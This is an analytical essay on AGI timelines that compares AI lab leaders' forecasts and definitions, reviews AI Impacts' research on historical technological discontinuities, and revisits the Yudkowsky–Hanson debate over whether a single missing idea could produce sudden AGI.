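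In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to direct a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026), and he wanted an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, notes that Amodei had seen little sense in such proposals in 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported him this time. If the labs do slow down and AGI arrives in 2030, nobody will be able to tell whether Amodei's forecast was wrong or the slowdown delayed AGI.

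### Demis Hassabis: scaling plus several advances

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. Since August 2026 he has been chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and he no longer manages the lab day to day, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

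Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, "and I mean all". He explained this in an answer at Davos in January 2026, which Marcus (2026) reprints in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis said AGI would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and create a new genre of art, as Picasso did. It would also need "physical intelligence", with elite athletes as the standard. He said that today's systems were "nowhere near" this, however many open mathematical problems they solved.

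At Davos, Hassabis thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. In New Delhi the next month, he listed three gaps, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*: continual learning, coherent long-term planning and consistency. He considered inconsistency the biggest obstacle, because a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary mathematics wrong if someone words the question differently. By April he had added better memory to the list, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He also said that scaling still worked but brought somewhat smaller gains than it used to.

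One breakthrough could close several of the four gaps. For example, a model that could learn lastingly from its mistakes might also become more consistent and remember more. Hassabis also expects some of the work to involve combining existing methods. In New Delhi he proposed combining the broad knowledge of models like Gemini with tree search, which simulates possible future moves. DeepMind used tree search in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Adding it to a model like Gemini sounds more like one of Altman's medium-sized breakthroughs than an advance as large as the transformer.

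Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In January 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030 (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). That December he told Axios it could be five to ten years away (Tom's Guide, 2026, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*), and he said the same in Davos and New Delhi. In April 2026 he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. A few weeks later, at Stanford, he said 2030, give or take a year. In October he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that it was two to three years away, adding, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

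Two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029, which falls inside the range Hassabis gave in January 2025, although the press reported his new estimate as a dramatic shortening. What he said in the winter of 2025–26 is the outlier. His reply at Davos came after Kantrowitz had asked him about Altman's suggestion that AGI had already gone by, and he may have been applying his definition as strictly as possible to rebut it. Tom's Guide attributes part of his newer confidence to the progress of agents, but also reports his admission that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI seriously, which is a reason to read the October figure with some care. Marcus sides with Hassabis's position at Davos and expects no AGI this decade.

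### Could an AI of 1911 discover general relativity?

Hassabis proposes testing whether a system is AGI by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and noticed that the effects of gravity and acceleration feel the same, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's laws do not fully explain. The system would have to work out for itself that these ideas and observations were connected. Hassabis said in New Delhi that finding the right question is much harder than solving a conjecture posed by someone else, and that the systems of February 2026 clearly could not do it. Exame describes a variant in which the system has the knowledge of 1901 and has to match Einstein's discoveries of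 1905.

This is a very good test of scientific creativity, but it would be hard to run. A few sentences from after 1915 in the training data could give away the answer. Leaving out everything written since 1911 would also remove most of the text that makes today's models capable, so a failure might only show that the model was trained on too little text.

It is also a strange test for AGI in the ordinary sense, because hardly any physicist alive in 1911 would have passed it. An AI that did the work of nearly every lawyer, programmer and accountant could still fail, and so would not be AGI under Hassabis's definition.

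### Shane Legg: minimal AGI first

Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, deals with this problem with two thresholds. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that in December 2025 he expected minimal AGI in roughly two years and full AGI three to six years after that.

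Legg's test for minimal AGI is more practical than one based on Einstein's theory. A system would first have to pass a large collection of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings would then spend months looking for a task it failed, and it would pass if they found none. Legg had described a simpler version in 2023, in Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, where he conceded that no set of tests can cover everything people do. He relies on the search for failures to address that gap.

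Legg has kept the same date, 2028, for years. In March 2024 he stood by an earlier prediction of a 50% chance of AGI by then, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% for minimal AGI and said it was premature to claim that anyone had achieved AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On November 25 he gave a higher provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

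Based on their statements, Legg and Hassabis, two founders of the same lab, are at least a year apart on when full AGI will arrive, although their forecasts sound similar. Hassabis now expects AGI by late 2029, and his definition is close to what Legg calls full AGI. Legg estimated a gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI, so if minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. He made that estimate a year ago and may have shortened it since.

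### Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun: new ideas are needed

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. In his account, researchers tried out ideas from about 2012 to 2020. After that they had a recipe that worked, which was to add data and compute, and companies liked it because it was a safer investment than paying people to look for something new. He said that data was now running short and compute was already very large, and he did not believe that a hundred times more compute would transform what AI can do.

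He thinks the problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Today's models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every problem they can find, yet they make silly mistakes in ordinary work. Amodei expects models to generalise once this training is broad enough, so the two men make opposite predictions about what will happen as labs add more kinds of tasks.

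Sutskever has no doubt that the goal is possible. In a University of Toronto speech quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*, he said the day would come when AI does "all the things that we can do". He dislikes the usual idea of AGI as a finished system that already knows every job, since no human meets that standard. He wants to build a system that can learn any job as well as a person does, and he told Patel that this would take five to twenty years, or until sometime between 2030 and 2045.

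SSI has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The August article also carried unconfirmed reports that the company was preparing a model that keeps learning. The largest labs spend far more than $7 billion, so the belief that ideas now matter more than scale suits SSI, and the opposite belief suits companies with enormous data centres.

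LeCun goes further than Sutskever. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). He raised $1.03 billion for it, according to *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* (The News International). He accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code and will be useful for much else, but says they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling them a dead end in July 2026.

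LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that learns to predict what will happen in its surroundings, including the results of its own actions. It could plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. A system can't predict every detail of a video, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, so LeCun's design first reduces what the system sees to an abstract summary that leaves out the unpredictable details. It then predicts how that summary will change.

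To show why text is not enough, LeCun likes to compare a large language model with a four-year-old child. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and its eyes send its brain something like 2 million bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of around three bytes each, which is also roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has received about as much data as the model through vision alone, and has learned how objects behave without reading anything.

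The comparison shows that video contains a vast amount of material that text models do not use, but not that they need it. Much visual information is repetitive, and blind children grow up with normal intelligence. LeCun may well be right that AI needs world models to control robots but wrong that it needs them for office work. In that case, world models would be necessary for AGI under Hassabis's definition but not under METR's, which leaves out physical tasks.

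LeCun has given no date for AMI's first general world model. He also disagrees with Amodei about the dangers of AI, and told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

### Jensen Huang and Elon Musk: here already, or next year

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, thinks AGI has arrived. In late 2025 he said there was already "enough general intelligence" to build an enormous number of useful applications, according to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026). In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." But he pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last. An agent might make an app that billions of people used for a while before it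 disappeared, he said. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Huang's claim is therefore weaker than the headline. He was describing a system that could succeed once by luck, and he would not trust it with a job like his own. Someone using Amodei's definition could accept everything Huang said about current systems and still conclude that AGI was some way off. Nvidia sells most of the chips the labs use, and its customers are more likely to keep buying if they think the chips have already produced AGI.

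Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, usually talks about AI that is smarter than any single human. In March 2024 he wrote on X that this would probably happen in 2025, and that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At Davos in January 2026 he predicted AI smarter than any single human for the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and AI smarter than all humans combined for 2030 or 2031. In less than two years, his forecast for AI smarter than any single human had slipped by one or two years.

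"Smarter" is also too vague to settle the question. In 2024, AI was already better than any single person at recalling facts but worse than most children at loading a dishwasher. Musk can reasonably claim that his forecast has come true for some abilities, and his critics can point to others where it hasn't.

### How have their earlier predictions turned out?

Amodei's record is the easiest to check, because he often names a skill and a deadline. In February, Patel reminded him of a prediction he had made three years earlier, that people would find it hard to tell a model from a well-educated human in an hour's conversation. Patel thought Amodei had been right, but he had expected a system that good to automate large parts of white-collar work, and that had not happened.

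In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He told Patel that the first part had come true at Anthropic and at many companies that use its models. In a June 2026 essay, after the year was up, he wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", which is less than he had predicted. He also called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion", because engineers also design, test and manage, and complained that people had taken him to mean that 90% of engineers would be out of work.

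His boldest forecast was a guess that powerful AI would arrive in 2026, or maybe 2027, and 2026 is nearly over. In February 2026 he told Patel that it clearly was not here and that everyone in Washington would know if it were. In September he was still asking for more time before models reached critical levels.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that no lab would reach AGI that year, and he was right. In March 2024, Legg said that models could only give their first answer and needed to learn to plan, criticise their plan and revise it. He expected them to learn this soon, and the first reasoning models came out six months later.

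Some of the sceptics' predictions have also failed. In 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within about a year, chatbots could answer such questions, though he could still object that describing how objects move is easier than moving them. In December 2024 Sutskever told a large AI conference that pretraining in its current form would end because there is only one internet to train on. Fourteen months later, Amodei said pretraining was still bringing gains.

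Forecasts of particular AI skills have held up fairly well, and optimists made better ones than sceptics. Forecasts of what those skills would lead to have done worse. Chatbots that could pass for an educated person did not replace office workers, and AI that wrote most of a company's code did not replace its engineers. Most definitions of AGI involve doing whole jobs, so the labs' good record of forecasting particular skills is only limited evidence for the dates above.

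### What do other researchers think?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers, most of whom worked at universities. Of those surveyed, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in producing AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still cited this result in October 2026. People often quote the figure as proof that researchers reject the labs' forecasts.

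The survey question was about whether present methods are enough, not when AGI will arrive, so the answers don't show how soon researchers expect it. Hassabis thinks scaling needs several further advances, so he could have answered "unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2029. Sutskever and LeCun would also have answered "unlikely", and Altman, who has talked about medium-sized breakthroughs, might have too. Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Huang belong with the minority who think present methods are enough, and Huang thinks they have already produced AGI. The lab heads disagree among themselves on this question about as much as they disagree with academics.

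The meaning of "current AI approaches" has also changed since AAAI published the survey. Reasoning models were six months old then, and a respondent could have counted them as a current approach or as the kind of new idea that scaling lacked. The coding agents that impressed Brockman in December 2025 did not exist yet. A researcher who answered "very unlikely" in early 2025 might give the same answer today, but it would be about a different set of approaches.

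The largest survey on dates is still the one AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. Because the estimate moved thirteen years towards the labs' dates in a single year, even before reasoning models appeared, 2047 is not a reliable guide to what researchers think now.

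Lab leaders know more about unreleased models than outside researchers do, but they also have a larger stake in the answer. Most of the outside researchers do not study AI progress itself. Neither group has shown that it can predict when AGI will arrive. The AAAI survey supports a narrower claim, that something beyond today's methods is probably missing, and several of the lab leaders agree.

The table gives each leader's most recent dated position, including those of Altman and Nadella.

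| Leader | Expected route | Expected date | What AGI means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Many medium-sized breakthroughs, no big one | By the end of 2026 (said in August 2026) | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work; also stresses inventing new things |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | More compute, better systems around the models, wide adoption | No date; not "anywhere close" in February 2026 | World economy grows 10% a year |
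| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Scaling of present methods, perhaps with continual learning | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 if scaling laws hold (June 2026) | Many copies of a system at Nobel Prize level |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Scaling plus several major advances | Late 2028 to late 2029 (October 2026) | All human cognitive abilities, including the highest creativity |
| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind) | Today's models with better reasoning and memory | 65% chance before 2028 (November 2026) | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive tasks most people can do |
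| Ilya Sutskever (SSI) | New research on how systems learn and generalise | 2030 to 2045 (November 2025) | Learns any job as well as a person |
| Yann LeCun (AMI) | World models instead of language models | No date | Human-level intelligence, including understanding of the physical world |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Present methods | Already here (March 2026) | Can build a billion-dollar company, even briefly |
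| Elon Musk (xAI) | Present methods with far more compute | End of 2026 or 2027 (January 2026) | Smarter than any single human |

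## How often has technology advanced in sudden jumps?

AGI has no precedent, so nobody can check the lab leaders' forecasts against earlier cases. But AI Impacts spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. Its researchers gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise (AI Impacts, 2019). They then measured 38 trends (37 by another of their counts) in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

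For each trend, a researcher judged whether past progress looked more linear or exponential, calculated the average rate, and extended the trend to see how many years ahead of it the next record was. If a faster pace lasted long enough, the researcher could treat it as a new trend and measure later records against it.

This arithmetic gives some odd results. Columbus crossed the Atlantic much faster on his second voyage than on his first, probably because his crew had made the crossing before and this time intended to reach the same place. *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (AI Impacts, 2019) counts the improvement as 1,465 years of progress. Because of cases like this, AI Impacts singles out "robust" discontinuities, which break clearly with an established trend.

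*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that passed that test and each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a superconducting ceramic. Five other events also passed the test, but each brought between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the trend, but the trends were too noisy or sparse for that to mean much.

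Of the trends, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had one about every thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. Grace had expected such jumps to be rarer.

### The atomic bomb: new physics and no weak version

Over about a thousand years, chemists took explosives from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years using the other curves its researchers tried for the earlier trend.

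Much of the explanation is physical. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists how much energy different materials store. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and compressed hydrogen, the best chemical fuel listed, holds 142. The weakest nuclear source holds more than 580,000, and uranium about 80 million. The table has nothing between the chemical and nuclear sources. Chemical reactions draw on the electromagnetic force, while nuclear reactions draw on the much stronger force inside the atomic nucleus.

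The first technology to use a powerful new principle can be weak. The first jet cars to beat piston-engined cars were only slightly faster, and their advantage grew over the following years. Grace argues that the atomic bomb could not have started like this, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, below which there is no nuclear explosion. A commenter on the article objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The United States later built one, the Davy Crockett, with the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. But it was also very small, so its power for its weight was still closer to that of other nuclear weapons than to that of TNT. It is also unclear whether a weak bomb would have been easier to make in 1945, when uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce.

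Early atomic bombs were a jump in explosive power for their weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with a share of the factories and research included. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. These figures are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

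One critic thinks attempts to explain away jumps like the bomb show that the whole debate about continuity is almost useless. Commenting on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, the critic argues that anyone with enough hindsight and enough variables can find one that rose smoothly. The critic would rather ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have grown steadily, for example, but their arrival was still sudden for the Aztecs.

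In March 1945 about 300 American bombers burned down much of Tokyo in one night, and in August a single plane destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. The bomb changed the price of explosives little, but it meant that air defences could no longer let even one bomber through. AI Impacts counts it among the ten large jumps. Since a jump in one measure may not appear in another, a forecast of "a jump in AI" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

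### The transatlantic flight: years of progress that did not count

For about eighty years, passenger liners gradually raised the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Then in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed of 106 knots was around four times that of the fastest liner, a jump that AI Impacts counts as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

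The record jumped that year because planes could finally fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, not because they had suddenly improved. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, though this comparison favors the plane by setting its top speed against a ship's average. But early planes flew only a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Planes became faster and flew farther for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, and then all the extra speed showed up in it at once.

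The intercontinental missile of 1957 followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can travel a long way only if it starts out very fast. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of about 7,000 knots. Any ballistic missile able to cross the ocean was therefore bound to break the speed record for delivering a weapon, and the first one beat it by about 500 years of progress. This would have surprised people who followed only that record, though anyone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted it.

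### Superconductors: a limit that was not there

Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance, but only when they are very cold. The first one, discovered in 1911, worked below 4.2 kelvin, or about −269 °C. Over the next 75 years researchers found others that worked at higher temperatures, raising the record by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1957 physicists produced a Nobel Prize-winning theory of superconductivity, which they took to imply that no superconductor could work above about 30 kelvin.

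In 1986, two researchers who had given up on metal alloys and turned to ceramics found one that superconducted at 35 kelvin. A year later, work following up their discovery produced a related ceramic that superconducted at 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* equates this second step to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The 1986 discovery was the more important idea, but it beat the old record by only 26 years' worth of progress, and Grace does not count it as a robust jump.

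The new class of materials allowed more records in quick succession until 1993, when progress at normal pressure stopped. According to Sabine's Newsletter, that year's record of 133 kelvin stood for decades, until researchers in Texas recently reached 151.

### The Great Eastern: 400 years ahead, or 11

At its launch in 1858, the Great Eastern had about six times the volume of any other ship. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, built it for a passenger trade to the Far East that never materialised. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years before it began laying telegraph cables.

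No full record of the largest ships exists, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. If their size was growing exponentially, the Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was 416 years ahead of the trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight. But faster-than-exponential growth fits the warships better, because one divided by the cube of their capacity falls in a nearly straight line over time. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve predicts ships of unlimited size, so the Great Eastern could be at most 11 years ahead, however big it was. For weight, the same kind of curve gives 13 years.

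Neither curve is reliable, because the exponential fits the data worse and the better-fitting curve predicts something impossible within a few years. Growth in ship size slowed, and nobody built a longer ship for about 40 years. How far ahead of the trend the ship was also depends on the measure used. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts it only about 40 years ahead by length.

Judging a jump in AI would raise the same difficulty. A new model 28 points above trend on Epoch AI's capability index would be almost five years ahead at the pace of models without reasoning, but two years ahead at the pace since reasoning models appeared.

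### Breakthroughs without jumps, and jumps without breakthroughs

Some of the most famous inventions caused no robust discontinuity on any measure that AI Impacts tried. Penicillin did not produce one in syphilis cases or deaths. An effective treatment already existed, although it was much more unpleasant to take. After the printing press appeared in Europe, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, but no single point stood far outside an already uneven trend. When jet-powered cars began setting land speed records, the record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164, again without a robust discontinuity.

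Printing and jets changed the rate of progress. Grace noticed sharp changes in this rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity of some size. Grace made this observation quickly and thought someone should check it. If it holds, a jump is often a sign that more fast progress is coming.

Large jumps also happened without any great new idea. The jump in ship size happened because Brunel wanted an enormous ship. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians, so it built a gun that fired shells 25 miles high, up from a previous record of about one mile, and accepted that it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Of the ten large events, only the atomic bomb and the superconductor came straight from a discovery in basic science. So the historical record can help us estimate how often a measure jumps for any reason,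 but not directly how many ideas AGI needs.

### How common are jumps when nobody goes looking for them?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) chose its cases because they looked abrupt, so the 32% figure is far too high for technology in general. The investigation treats it as a loose upper bound.

To get a fairer figure, Sempere took 50 technologies, from candles to radar, from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, equal to 24% of the 50 technologies. Guessing that a third of those 12 would hold up under closer study, he estimated that about 10% of technologies have had a large, robust jump at some point.

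That guess has some support. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already investigated eight of the 50 and found large, robust jumps in three. The researcher also warned that some of the categories, such as robotics, are very broad. A broad field contains many technologies, so one of them may well have jumped even if jumps are rare.

The chance of a large jump in any particular decade is much smaller. Sempere estimated that a technology that will have a large jump at some point has roughly a 1% chance of it in a given year. Combined with the 10% chance that a technology has such a jump at all, this gives about a 1% chance per decade for a technology picked at random. For AI he raised the 10% to 30% and the yearly chance to 2%, which gives between 5% and 6% per decade, but he admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment.

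Jumps were also much more common in measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend for features and 0.7 for everything else. Six of its trends measured something close to a product's purpose, such as how well a treatment works, and they had two jumps between them, neither large. People buy ships to carry things and have little reason to keep increasing their size for its own sake. Many companies are competing to make AI more capable in general, so a broad measure of AI ability should be less prone to jumps than the height of a shell's flight. But six trends is a small sample, and measures of usefulness are often so poor that a jump could go unnoticed.

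### Which of these causes could apply to AGI?

A jump like the atomic bomb's would require a principle of intelligence that is as far beyond today's methods as nuclear energy is beyond chemical energy, and that doesn't work at all on a small scale. The second condition looks hard to meet, because researchers can usually test a new kind of AI with a small, inexpensive model. They haven't found a learning algorithm that does nothing at all below a certain size, though they haven't proved that none exists.

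Thresholds are a more likely cause. To take over a whole job, an AI has to be good enough at every part of it, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough for the road, they may be so good at noticing bicycles that cyclists' safety improves suddenly. But AI Impacts argues that machines rarely have to replace a person all at once. Drivers used computers to navigate long before computers could drive, so improvements in navigation reached the road gradually.

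This answer works well for jobs where people can use AI as a tool before it can do the whole job, as programmers have. It is weaker for anything that requires AI to work without humans. The number of companies that run with no staff could stay near zero for years and then rise sharply, just as planes had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly all the way across. People who had been measuring the separate skills involved would have some warning, as they did with planes.

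Superconductors are the precedent that most weakens the case for ruling out a jump. Experts had a successful theory and a long, slow trend that agreed with it, yet they were wrong about a class of materials that hardly anyone had tried. AI researchers have no comparably good theory for predicting what an untried method could do. If Sutskever or LeCun is right that a different kind of system would learn much better, its first version might barely beat existing models and the next might be far ahead. In the 1980s, the rest of the field had a year's notice of the larger advance because the first result was public, but an AI company could take both steps in private.

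AI is less likely to jump the way the Great Eastern did, through one project spending far more than any other, because spending on AI is already growing so fast. Training compute is rising fivefold a year, so a secret project with ten thousand times its rivals' compute would be less than six years ahead of the trend. That would not meet AI Impacts' ten-year standard, although a six-year lead in AI could matter more than a 400-year lead in shipbuilding.

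The base rate of sudden jumps is most useful to someone who knows nothing special about the technology in question. In 1935, a forecaster who knew only the history of explosives would reasonably have given almost no chance to a bomb thousands of times stronger than TNT within ten years. By 1939 physicists knew about nuclear fission, and the history of explosives was much less relevant. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that AGI is a similar exception and found them uncompelling, but it considers the question open. A low base rate is a good reason to doubt a jump that someone predicts only because AGI would be important, but a much weaker reason to doubt one predicted from a specific argument about how intelligence works.

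## Could general intelligence depend on one missing idea?

Sutskever and LeCun both think that today's AI lacks something basic. A stronger version of this view holds that a single idea is missing, and that whoever finds it will go from an unimpressive system to AGI almost at once. The case for it has three premises:

1. A small change in design can produce an enormous change in ability, since humans far outdo chimpanzees after a short evolutionary separation.
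2. The brain's way of learning is simple enough for a small group to discover.
3. A nearly complete design is of little use until someone finds the last part, so no series of weaker versions will come first.

If all three are true, the last discovery brings a jump. Even a simple and powerful idea would bring gradual progress if half of it gave half the benefit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, defended a version of this view in 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his prediction of a fast, local increase in capability, which he called "foom". The increase would take weeks or hours and leave one AI far smarter than anything else.

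The two men met for a live debate in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, according to Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). Hanson thought the key issue was the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking, meaning the general design of a mind rather than its knowledge. If they are very powerful, an AI built on one of them might find the next faster than all rival teams combined. After a few such steps, it could learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knows.

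### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Humans have since built cities and rockets, while chimpanzees survive only where humans let them. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a few changes to a brain's architecture can matter enormously. He also pointed out that a chimpanzee cannot work as a scientist in human society.

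Hanson attributes the gap to culture. Language let humans pass on what they learned more precisely than other apes could, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for that knowledge. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and after that it accumulates. He adds that whatever first set humans apart made the number of people the world could support grow faster, as farming and industry did later, but did not immediately raise that number. A sudden gain in individual intelligence should have shown up in that number sooner.

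His answer about chimpanzee scientists is less convincing. He says that chimpanzees are clever enough for simple jobs but, like most animals, refuse to take orders. That may explain why people don't employ them, but it hardly explains why they don't do science. He is more convincing when he points out that people with low IQs cannot do top-level science either, and nobody has shown that their brains have a different architecture.

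In a different reply, Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, argues that scientific ability may have appeared suddenly in humans because evolution had not been selecting for it until then. It had selected apes for surviving and getting on with other apes, and it is not clear that humans are unusually good at those things. AI developers do aim at such abilities, so they should come across intermediate versions, such as a system with a chimpanzee-sized brain that thinks like a person but somewhat worse.

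A jump could also come from more hardware. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so perhaps adding hardware brings disproportionately large gains. But AI Impacts argues that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would be using enormous amounts of it long before they reached AGI. Developers do already use enormous amounts of hardware.

So the comparison with chimpanzees shows that a modest amount of evolution can lead to human intelligence, but it is a poor guide to how suddenly AI will reach it. Language models start with much of the written record of human culture, so they cannot gain from acquiring it a second time.

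### Is the brain's way of learning simple?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain to prepare for brain-like AI, makes the most developed recent case for a missing idea. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He expects them never to reach AGI, no matter how much their developers add to them.

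Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of data. People used that same design, without modification, to invent farming, science and computers. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, he concludes that at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

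Byrnes also expects the method to need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train an AI to human level from scratch and run it at human speed. That would be a thousandth of the compute that went into training language models in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build AGI once the method was known, and governments would learn little from counting data centres. Much of the rest of the essay depends on this estimate, but he does not defend it there.

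Hanson argued in 2011 that architecture matters much less than content. Studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements, and intelligence covers such a wide range of tasks that one insight is unlikely to improve them all. His main example was Doug Lenat, whose program Eurisko had the AI architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that a system learns faster the more it already knows, and went on to build Cyc, an enormous store of hand-entered knowledge.

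Deep learning has since tested both men's views. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Hanson's position implied deep learning could not work, because every skill would need its own engineering. Language models did beat Cyc with one general architecture, but they needed trillions of words of content. Hanson had also written that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. That describes the years since 2020 rather well, and no small team has taken over the world in that time.

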